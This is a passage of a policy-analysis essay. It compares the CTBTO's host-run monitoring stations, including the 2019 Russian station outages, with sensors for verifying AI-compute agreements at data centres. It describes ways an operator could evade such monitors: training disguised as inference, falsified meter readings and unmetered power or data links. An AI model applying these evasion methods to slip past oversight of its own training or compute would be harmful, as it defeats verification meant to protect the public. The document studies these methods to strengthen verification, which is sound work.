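| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Sending again |
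| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Did not stop | Away from the plume | Sending |

Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov instead called data transmission "strictly voluntary" and said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development.

Zerbo was diplomatic, and on the same day he praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation" and announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed and were "backfilling" their missing data, according to TASS. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) also reports that two stations had returned, but names the one in the Altai region (Zalesovo) instead of Bilibino. Zerbo's account is probably more reliable because the CTBTO was receiving the data. Dubna and Kirov, the two stations nearest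 the accident, were still off when Meduza published on 21 August.

The shutdowns look deliberate, because three stations stopped at about the time the plume was due, while the two that never stopped were well away from its path. According to Meduza, the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, suggested that Russia wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2019). The mix of radioactive isotopes in the air could have revealed something about the engine's design.

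No public evidence shows that anyone ordered the stations to stop. Their locations and timing are also reasons for caution, because Bilibino is in the far east of Siberia, outside the simulated plume, and Kirov stopped about a day before the plume was due.

Russia's first explanation can be tested against the later data. If only the communication link failed, the stations would have kept collecting and measuring air samples, and could have sent a complete set of spectra afterwards. An unexplained gap in the measurements would count against that explanation. Zerbo confirmed that Peleduy and Bilibino were sending old data, but the reports from August and September 2019 do not show whether Dubna and Kirov ever supplied theirs.

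Even complete spectra would leave some doubt. A signature does not prove when somebody made it, so the operators could have examined the results before signing and sending them. A laboratory could measure the original filters again, but some of the evidence decays quickly. Russia's weather service reported barium-139 in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, and that isotope has a half-life of about 83 minutes, so a filter would have none left to measure after a week.

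The CTBTO confirmed that one seismic and three infrasound stations elsewhere had detected the explosion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, said that the network was "too dense" for a country to hide an event by withholding data, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). He was right about the explosion, but the missing data may still have concealed what exploded. The best-placed foreign radionuclide stations were in Mongolia and northern China. In a simulation, the plume reached the Mongolian capital only on 18 August, ten days after the accident, and by then it was presumably much diluted.

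### What a State owes before the treaty is in force

Ryabkov had a point, because the treaty's duties did not yet bind Russia, even though Russia had ratified it at the time. The Nyonoksa explosion was apparently a reactor accident, not a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, however, such an accident will not excuse a country from sending its stations' data, because the duty to supply data does not depend on what the data show.

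Sending data is not always entirely voluntary for a host. A host with a facility agreement in force may have promised to send its data. International law also requires a State that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, unless the State has made clear that it does not intend to join. Governments usually take this to rule out nuclear tests, but it would be much harder to argue that a week without radionuclide data defeats the treaty's purpose.

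Other governments also have fewer ways to get an answer until the treaty enters into force. Osugi lists three remedies that are unavailable until then: formal requests for clarification, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures such as advance notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. With these, the United States could have demanded an explanation of the 2020 signal, or asked for an inspection if it had strong enough grounds. For now, governments can ask questions through diplomatic channels, but the treaty does not oblige anyone to reply.

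### How much an outage proves

Innocent outages are common. The CTBTO reports that its communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average link was down for

(1 − 0.966) × 8,760 ≈ 298 hours

Long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites caused most of the shortfall. Excluding those sites, availability was 99.60 per cent, or about 35 hours of downtime per link. These figures cover only the communication links. A station can also stop recording while its link is working, and data held up by a broken link may arrive later.

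Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a host is interfering with a station at a given moment, and that interference always causes an outage. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of interference once an outage has occurred:

P(interference | outage) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.034) ≈ 0.029

The outage makes interference about 29 times as likely, but that raises the chance to only about 3 per cent. But interference need not cause an outage, because a false signal can arrive on time with a valid signature. If only half of all interference caused outages, the figure would fall to about 1.5 per cent. A suspicious event nearby justifies a higher starting estimate. If that estimate is 1 in 100, a single outage raises it to about 23 per cent.

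The next table uses the same starting estimate of 1 in 1,000. Its figures for several silent stations are based on the assumption that an interfering host silences all of them together.

| Observation | Chance without interference | Chance of interference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One outage, cause unknown | 3.4% | 3% |
| One outage, no known power cut or maintenance | About 0.4% | About 20% |
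| Two outages with independent causes | 0.12% | 46% |
| Three outages with independent causes | 0.004% | 96% |
| Three outages, where a shared fault silences all three stations 0.1% of the time | About 0.1% | 49% |

The 20 per cent is only a rough guide, because the CTBTO's adjusted figure excludes whole sites rather than individual hours. But it shows why the operator's explanation matters. An outage becomes much more suspicious if the PTS can rule out the usual causes, and much less so if the operator can document a power cut.

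Several silent stations in one country are far stronger evidence than one, if their faults are independent. At the 2025 average, the chance that at least five of seven independent links are down at a given moment is about one in a million. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who also found it extraordinarily unlikely that five of the Russian stations would independently go quiet within days of one another.

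But stations in one country often share a contractor, a national data centre, a source of funding or a dispute with Vienna. As the last row of the table shows, even a rare shared fault can reduce near certainty to an even chance. If more stations then went silent, that would add almost nothing to the evidence, because the same fault would explain all the outages.

All five of China's certified stations stopped sending data in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. The CTBTO explained that the stations had finished testing and certification and that contracts for the work afterwards were still being negotiated, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The US State Department nevertheless listed interference with the flow of station data among its concerns about China in 2020. The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission disputed this, according to Arms Control Association's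 *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. An analyst who treated the five outages as independent, rather than as possibly sharing a cause, would have been almost certain of tampering.

A shared fault is a less convincing explanation in the Russian case. A sudden failure of a national link should have silenced all seven stations at once, but they stopped on different days and two kept sending. An order from the ministry that ran them would explain this more easily. Dalnoki-Veress's calculation rules out a coincidence between independent faults, but it cannot by itself distinguish an order from an unusual series of connected faults.

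Governments also need to know what an outage could have hidden. Threshold monitoring estimates the smallest event that the network could have detected at a given time and place, and the IDC now has an updated display for it, supplied by NORSAR. If a seismic station stops sending data but stations abroad would still have recorded any explosion above 500 tonnes, the outage leaves doubt mainly about smaller explosions.

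## What sensors at an AI data centre can measure

Test-ban sensors all help to determine whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion. An agreement on AI could set several kinds of limit, and each would need different measurements.

An agreement might cap the number of AI chips at a site, in which case the verification body (the outside organisation that checks compliance) would need to know which chips are there. It might restrict large training runs, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers, but leave operators free to run finished models for their customers (inference). Or it might limit the amount of computation. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a rule based on computation, which required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With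 Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes work an operator declares from work it hides in a known or secret data centre. Sensors inside a data centre mainly help detect hidden work on known machines. They cannot reveal a site that the verification body has not been told about.

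| Sensor | What it reads | What it could help to show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the supply to a building or rack | Electrical power, ideally several times a second | Whether the load has the rhythm of training; a rough limit on total computation | Which operations used the energy |
| Current probe on one chip's supply cable | Changes in current, up to millions of times a second | What kind of work the chip is doing | Every chip without a probe |
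| Network recorder | Data entering or leaving a group of chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Work whose results stay inside |
| Camera | Racks, cables and doors | Whether somebody has moved chips or touched a sensor | What the chips are computing |

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip's electricity use precisely might require changes to the servers and thousands of extra devices.

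### Whether the chips are there

Security cameras are already common in data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites, and having inspectors check them on site. Once inspectors had counted the chips, the cameras could show whether anyone later added or removed any. Inspectors could also check the building's design during construction to make sure it had no hidden rooms.

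A power meter is a useful cross-check because chips cannot compute without power. But the meter has to cover the whole supply, so inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also compare the metered power with the capacity of the site's cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

### Recognising training from a chip's current

In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data (the forward pass), works out how to change the model's internal numbers (the backward pass), and makes the changes (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The update usually stands out most because the chip spends much of it waiting for memory and so briefly draws less power.

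In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise these patterns. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking ten million readings a second. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, mostly by how the signal was spread across frequencies.

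The program classified 97 per cent of the recordings correctly when tested on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have been correct 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 1/256 as many readings, so the very fast probe was not essential.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference by four methods. They trained the program on three of the methods and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each method in turn. It detected at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of the methods, and 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. An extra rule raised the figure for the hardest method to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers had designed the rule for that method, so the result is a poor guide to how well the program would detect a new one. In the examples they report,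 disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Rahman and Tajdari got similar accuracy without a probe by reading the chips' own counters for power, temperature and activity once a second. Across nine types of Nvidia chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. This method needs no new sensors, but an operator who controls the software could report invented readings or replay old ones unless protections in the chip prevent this. An external probe avoids that weakness.

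### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A program that has learned to recognise AI training from one set of recordings may fail on another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. One labelled every recording of prompt processing as training, although prompt processing is ordinary inference. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one run of hidden training.

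Kimpson therefore reversed the method. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verification body records the current during that work, and a program flags anything that looks different from the declared work. The program does not need examples of training runs to learn from. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, and the declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling.

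The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a second test, it monitored the current continuously and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

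The experiment produced only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for just 28 minutes of that time. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour. At a busy data centre with thousands of chips, even a much lower rate would overwhelm the inspectors. The experiment also used a single small model, with 168 million parameters (internal numbers), whereas a commercial operator might have to declare many kinds of work.

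The method depends heavily on which activities the recordings of declared work include. When Kimpson left idling out, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle, which an inspector would soon notice. Including some training by mistake was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training while still raising no alarm during declared work. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves, but a monitor that catches undisguised training may still miss disguised training.

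Recordings also go out of date. A reference made in about four minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, so the verification body would need recordings from several sessions.

An alarm from this monitor indicates that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. For example, the monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. The operator might have an innocent explanation, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate, much like a failed signature check at a test-ban station.

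### Finding the rhythm of training in a facility's power

Probes on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a data centre's power supply could show.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The chips draw about 30 per cent less power during the exchange, so the whole site's consumption rises and falls at regular intervals. Inference usually doesn't produce this pattern, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

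The beat drifts when chips overheat or a network link slows down. In the simulations, a simple test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of training runs with a steady beat, but only 23 per cent once the beat drifted moderately. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts five minutes of readings into *N* overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. If *L*(*k*, *j*) is the strength of frequency step *k* in frame *j*, the software looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

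*V* = max (1/*N*) × [ Σ *L*(*kⱼ*, *j*) − Σ |*kⱼ* − *kⱼ₋₁*| ]

The first sum raises the score of a path that stays on a strong signal, and the second lowers it when the path jumps between frequencies. A beat that drifts gradually therefore scores higher than random noise, whose strongest frequency jumps about. The software reports training when *V* is above a threshold that only 1 per cent of simulated windows without a large training run exceed.

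At this 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32 per cent, because a second covers about one whole beat and the average largely cancels it out. A meter that recorded only hourly totals could not detect training runs this way.

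A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. Even against the strongest disguise they tested, which hid up to 73 per cent of individual windows, the combined test detected 44 per cent of runs within the first hour and at least 87 per cent within a day. Watching for longer would have helped little, because nearly all the undetected runs produced too little evidence ever to raise an alarm.

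In a trial with a very small model, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. That might deter a company, but a government with spare chips and a strong reason to cheat could decide to accept it.

All the power readings in this study were simulated, because measurements from large data centres are proprietary. The simulated training loads follow published descriptions of real ones, but the researchers devised the inference loads themselves and have not checked them against real readings. This makes false alarms hard to judge, because processing a large batch of prompts can also produce a regular beat. The method detects a beat but not the size of the training run behind it, which would be a problem if an agreement allowed small runs. Operators may also install batteries to smooth a site's power for the sake of the electricity grid, and these could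 remove the beat from the meter's readings. The verification body would then need a meter on the batteries or between them and the chips.

### How much computation an energy reading allows

If an agreement limits the amount of computation, the verification body could start by counting the hours that chips are active. Suppose an operator declares 10^24 operations on chips that can each do 10^15 a second, and that such work normally runs at 40 per cent of peak speed. The work should take about 694,000 chip-hours. If the meters show a million chip-hours, the operator may have hidden some work, or its software may have run at 28 per cent of peak speed. Baker and colleagues note that real utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

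Every operation uses energy, so energy seems a more direct measure, but the amount used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending mainly on the number format, which sets how precisely the chip stores each number. Many low-energy operations can therefore use the same total energy as a few high-energy ones, so a true reading can leave the question unresolved, as the Kazakh record from June 2020 did.

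The researchers calculated how much hidden work a reading could leave room for. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and let each declared operation cost between *r*_low and *r*_high. Hidden operations cost *r*_hidden, and *b* is the slack from uncertainty about overheads such as idle power and cooling. As a share of capacity, the energy budget allows

hidden work ≤ *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + *b*

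Take a machine that can do 100 units of work in a month, and an operator that declares 50. Each declared unit costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, each hidden unit costs 1.0, and the overhead slack is worth another 5. An honest operator might need 70 units of energy for the declared work, so the verification body has to accept that much. A cheating operator does the same work for 50, which leaves 20, plus the 5 from overheads. That pays for 25 hidden units, a quarter of the machine's capacity:

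0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) / 1.0 + 0.05 = 0.25

The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. It has 50 units of spare capacity here, so energy is the tighter limit. If the operator declared 90 units, the energy limit would allow 41 hidden units, but the machine would have room for only 10. The worst case for the verification body is about 68 declared units and 32 hidden ones. Knowing more precisely how much energy the declared work uses would greatly reduce the amount of work that could be hidden. In the original example, narrowing the range to between 1.0 and 1.1 would reduce it from 25 units to 10.

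Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, an A100 could hide work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes twice as fast. The calculation assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the declared capacity in a run that used the same energy as an honest one. The most that an A100 could really hide is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times its declared capacity.

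More information and stronger assumptions reduce the limit step by step:

| What the verification body knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as the AI computations the researchers measured | 0.071 |
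| Also that the chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 |

The last figure is far more than a meter alone can achieve. Running the work again helps only if the verification body knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing this is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The assumption about how much energy hidden work uses rests on two examples, and a cheat might find work that uses less. The researchers also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would include power supply losses and some of the energy used for cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

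These fractions matter because data centres are large. At peak speed, 100,000 A100s would take about 37 days to perform 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold. The researchers have not extended their limit from one chip to a whole site. If it applied to a whole site, hidden work could reach the threshold in 32 days with a limit of 1.16, 90 days with a limit of 0.41 and about 21 months with a limit of 0.059. So even the tightest limit would only delay a hidden run of that size.

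### Recording a cluster's network traffic

Network recorders provide evidence about what work the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the links between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the data passing through and send only those to the verification body, and the operator would keep the data.

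Later, the verification body could pick some hashes and ask for the data behind them. A secure facility would check that the data matched and run the declared computation again to see whether it gave the same results. If the operator had misreported a share *p* of its records, *k* random checks would find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding one.

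Like the Soviet host in Simmons's design, the operator would want to be sure the device sent out nothing else. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verification body. Each side could then check the other's equipment without a processor that both had to trust.

Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. It would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but it would not stop the work itself. Small variations in a model's answers could still carry hidden information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that stricter control over how models generate answers would reduce this leak.

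The design also assumes that the cluster has no other connection to the outside. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise stresses that network recorders must intercept all or almost all communication. Recorders between the chips could give more direct evidence of hidden work, but Baker and colleagues warn that full coverage would require redesigning some hardware next to the chips.

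### A meter the operator cannot falsify

All the studies of external power and current measurements assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. In the simulations of facility power, the verification body installs and owns the meter. In the supply-current experiment, it owns the probe, which the operator cannot touch. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such a probe to need a tamper-resistant readout and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator.

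If an AI agreement relied on host-run sensors, as the test-ban network does, an operator that could feed the meter a false signal would not need to disguise its training. The operator could avoid the slower training and 93 per cent extra computation that disguise requires, and the readings would still carry valid signatures. The detection rates would therefore apply to a host-run meter only if seals, inspections or other safeguards kept the operator from interfering with it.

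## Whether the conditions that protect the test-ban network hold at a data centre

Hosts of test-ban stations could falsify their readings too. This risk is tolerable because explosions are hard to hide from other countries and most hosts have no reason to hide them. Neither is generally true of the work inside a data centre.

### Evidence from other countries

North Korea hosts no test-ban stations, yet the network detected all six of its known nuclear tests, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). All of that evidence came from other countries. (Mauricio Baker later led the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements.)

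A training run sends no comparable signal across a border. Other governments can see a data centre's building and cooling equipment, and may learn how much electricity it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that searches for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and missed every smaller one.

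But the images show only that a data centre exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a site's total electricity use can help to expose an undeclared data centre but reveals very little about what its chips are computing. Newer methods that look for the regular changes in power use during training need a fast meter on the site's own supply. A host-run sensor may therefore provide the only physical evidence of what a data centre is doing, and this is the most serious weakness of host operation.

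Adding sensors at the same site helps less than adding stations in other countries. Suppose a host has an 80 per cent chance of falsifying any one sensor without leaving a trace. If it must falsify three sensors in unrelated ways, its chance of success falls to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If one method works on all three, such as corrupting the computer that collects their readings, the chance stays at 80 per cent. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each device its own secret key, so that breaking into one does not give the host access to the others. This makes cheating harder, but the host still controls the building that contains all the devices.

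People may be the nearest equivalent to a station abroad. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and all three can work even if the host has falsified every meter. They work less well when only a few loyal people know about the cheating, and a government might keep a small, carefully chosen team quiet for years.

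### Hosts with a reason to cheat

Eighty-nine States host test-ban stations. After a suspicious event, usually only one of them, perhaps with its allies, has a reason to falsify data. A station in Kazakhstan, which had no reason to falsify the data, recorded the disputed signal of June 2020. At a data centre, by contrast, the sensor always monitors its own host.

Russia's radionuclide stations were briefly in the same position after the Nyonoksa accident, when most of them stopped sending data. A data-centre host that broke an agreement would have a reason every day to hide evidence.

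Nuclear verification already treats such sites differently. At nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) installs its own cameras, seals and radiation detectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. Baker adds that such monitors had their own power supply and could X-ray large cargo.

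Using the host's equipment has some precedent. In inspections under START I, a later American–Soviet treaty, the inspected State supplied some of the instruments, and the inspectors could test them against calibration standards. But the inspectors were there to watch the measurement. Leaving a host alone with the instruments is unusual in arms control, and the test-ban network can probably accept this only because it doesn't depend on the suspect's own stations.

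It also matters who the host is. If governments are honest and the worry is that companies will break the rules, a national agency could run the sensors, since it would have little to hide. This would be a sensible way to enforce a domestic law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes instead that the most dangerous violators are well-resourced States. A State's own agency offers little protection against violations by that State.

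### Data that others can check

The IDC sends raw station data to all signatory States, so a government that distrusts the IDC can do its own analysis. Data-centre records are much more sensitive. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken from a chip 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, even if the chip has security features meant to keep those data private. They do not think readings combined across many chips pose the same risk.

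The two kinds of power sensor therefore raise different problems. Even at its reduced rate, Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took about 39,000 readings a second, far above the rate at which readings can leak data. A whole-site meter used to look for training needs only about two readings a second. An operator could share these readings more safely, although they might still show a competitor when a large training run began, or show a rival government how busy a military site was.

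The need for secrecy is a good reason to let the host keep the raw readings. Baker's list of precautions in nuclear inspections includes cameras that do not transmit live pictures. For AI, Harack and colleagues propose that the host keep its data and send out only hashes, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design. Later checks would take place in a neutral data centre that the two sides had built and inspected together, and only the results would leave the building.

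The drawback is that fewer governments could check the evidence. A country outside the neutral data centre would have to accept a verdict from those inside. Secrecy thus strengthens the case for host control of the data but removes one of the protections that make host control acceptable under the test ban.

### Cables that the host can move

A State can weaken a test's seismic waves by decoupling, but it cannot steer them around stations abroad. At a data centre, however, the centre's own staff install the cables that carry electricity and data. If they connect some of the chips to an unmetered generator, the meter on the main supply will still produce accurate readings with valid signatures, but those readings will omit the power those chips draw from the generator.

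To rule this out, the host has to show that the monitored cables are the only ones. Harack and colleagues explain that proving such a negative often requires an exhaustive search, and that smaller electronics make the search harder. Data can leave a building through a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, and somebody could fly a transmitter into a data centre on a small drone. The monitors at Votkinsk had an easier job because they were looking for objects the size of a missile, and the treaty they worked under also banned open underground passages out of the factory.

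Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but not the operator's code. A false meter reading would also be less useful to a cheat, because the isolated chips could not efficiently join a large training run. But a host that maintained the network alone could add a cable after the inspectors left.

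A training run can also be split across sites. Scher and Thiergart think that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. If the meter at one of them fails, the meters at the others record only their own share of the work, whereas a failed seismic station's neighbours may still record an explosion. For both reasons, outsiders need to inspect the boundary of a site even if the host runs the meter.

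### The number of sites and how often they change

Data centres are much harder to count than the treaty's 321 stations. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still relied on a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at between 10,000 and 30,000. These figures include data centres that do no AI work and probably miss some Chinese and private corporate sites. After three years of heavy construction, the number above 10 megawatts is now probably higher than they estimated.

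The number of chips gives another rough guide to the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. At 100,000 chips per site, they would fill about 200 sites, fewer than the number of stations in the test-ban network. At 10,000 per site, they would fill about 2,000. An agreement could therefore make monitoring much easier by concentrating chips in fewer places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

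The PTS has certified test-ban stations slowly, about 294 since 2000, or roughly 11 a year. At that rate, certifying 1,325 data centres would take more than a century. Fitting a meter in an industrial park is easier than building a station in Antarctica, but even at ten times the speed the work would take about 12 years. By then operators would have replaced most of the chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would also need constant revision.

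This seems to favour host operation, since local staff could keep thousands of sensors working through repeated rebuilding. But the IAEA manages a similar number of sites with its own inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That number of facilities is close to the top of the 2023 range for large data centres.

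Random checks can reduce the work, but they are better at finding misused chips than a falsified meter. Let *N* be the total number of chips and *M* the number a violation would need. If inspectors repeat their checks *F* times a year and want a probability *p* of finding at least one of the *M* chips, Baker calculates that the number they must examine each year is

*n* = *F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

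If there are 20.2 million chips and a violation needs 10,000 of them, inspectors who check once a year would need to sample about 4,650 chips (*n*) to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. That is manageable, provided that they can examine any chip they choose and recognise altered or undeclared chips.

A single false meter reading, however, could hide the work of 10,000 chips, even if every chip were properly registered. If one site out of 1,325 had a falsified meter, inspectors would have to visit about 1,190 sites to have a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. If hosts ran the monitoring equipment, the verification body would have less maintenance to do, but it might need to carry out more inspections.

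### What the published proposals say about ownership

Writing for Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported that, across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as States that inspected one another. They therefore recommend continuous monitoring for AI, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Their proposed organisation would follow the technical design of the test-ban network and the institutional model of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

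They do not say who should own or run the sensors. Their examples of remote monitoring include both cameras that the IAEA installs and test-ban stations that the host States own. Their finding therefore supports continuous monitoring but not host operation in particular.

Ownership also matters because, under their plan, an unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, so no State would have to accuse a powerful rival. A host that ran the sensor could prevent the inspection by falsifying the reading.

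Baker is more positive about the test-ban network's record, finding no known major failure, but takes the methods for AI mainly from IAEA and American–Russian inspections. The table shows what each proposal says about who handles the equipment.

| Proposal | Who would handle the equipment |
|---|---|
| Baker | Inspectors would check chips that contain built-in monitoring features, with help from video surveillance |
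| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors would count chips and set up cameras; both sides would have to trust the computers used to rerun declared work |
| Harack and colleagues | The two sides would build devices together or inspect each other's; the verifier could also install its own monitors |
| Baker and colleagues | Both sides would vet the network recorders; physically secured computers would analyse the sensor data |
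| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips; the United States and China could also verify independently |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | They leave open who would run the system |

Harack and colleagues come closest to giving the host its own sensor. If neither side trusts any single network recorder, they suggest installing two or three, supplied by the verifier, the host and perhaps a third party. The recorders would hash the same traffic, and any mismatch would alert everyone. This resembles Simmons's chain, except that the devices work in parallel. The host would have a device it can trust, but that device would not be the only source of evidence.

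### The case for host operation

The best argument for host-run sensors is that governments might accept them sooner. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on satellites instead. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, States would once have considered unannounced inspections "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The IAEA began with research reactors and gained wider powers as governments became used to it. Host-run sensors could be a similar first step, and using imperfect ones may be better than waiting years for ideal ones.

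An AI agreement that starts with host-run sensors risks never moving beyond them. Before 1991, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to those that the IAEA inspected. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but each State had to accept them separately, and many still had not done so three decades later. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to tighten its rules without a new treaty, such as revisable manuals like those of the test ban.

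Cost is a weaker argument for host operation. Data centres already have electricity meters and technicians, which would make host operation cheap, but independent monitoring need not be expensive by the industry's standards either. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, or roughly $115,000 for each of some 1,300 facilities. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million. Even if inspecting a data centre with 10,000 H100s cost ten times as much as inspecting a nuclear facility, the annual bill would be less than half a per cent of the price of the chips.

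A government might let its own officers read a meter at a military data centre but refuse to admit foreigners. Yet a government that wanted to hide a training run would probably choose such a site. There may be ways to protect secrets without leaving the host to run the sensors alone. Nuclear inspectors have counted warheads under soft covers that concealed their design. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the host moved them to an undisclosed location.

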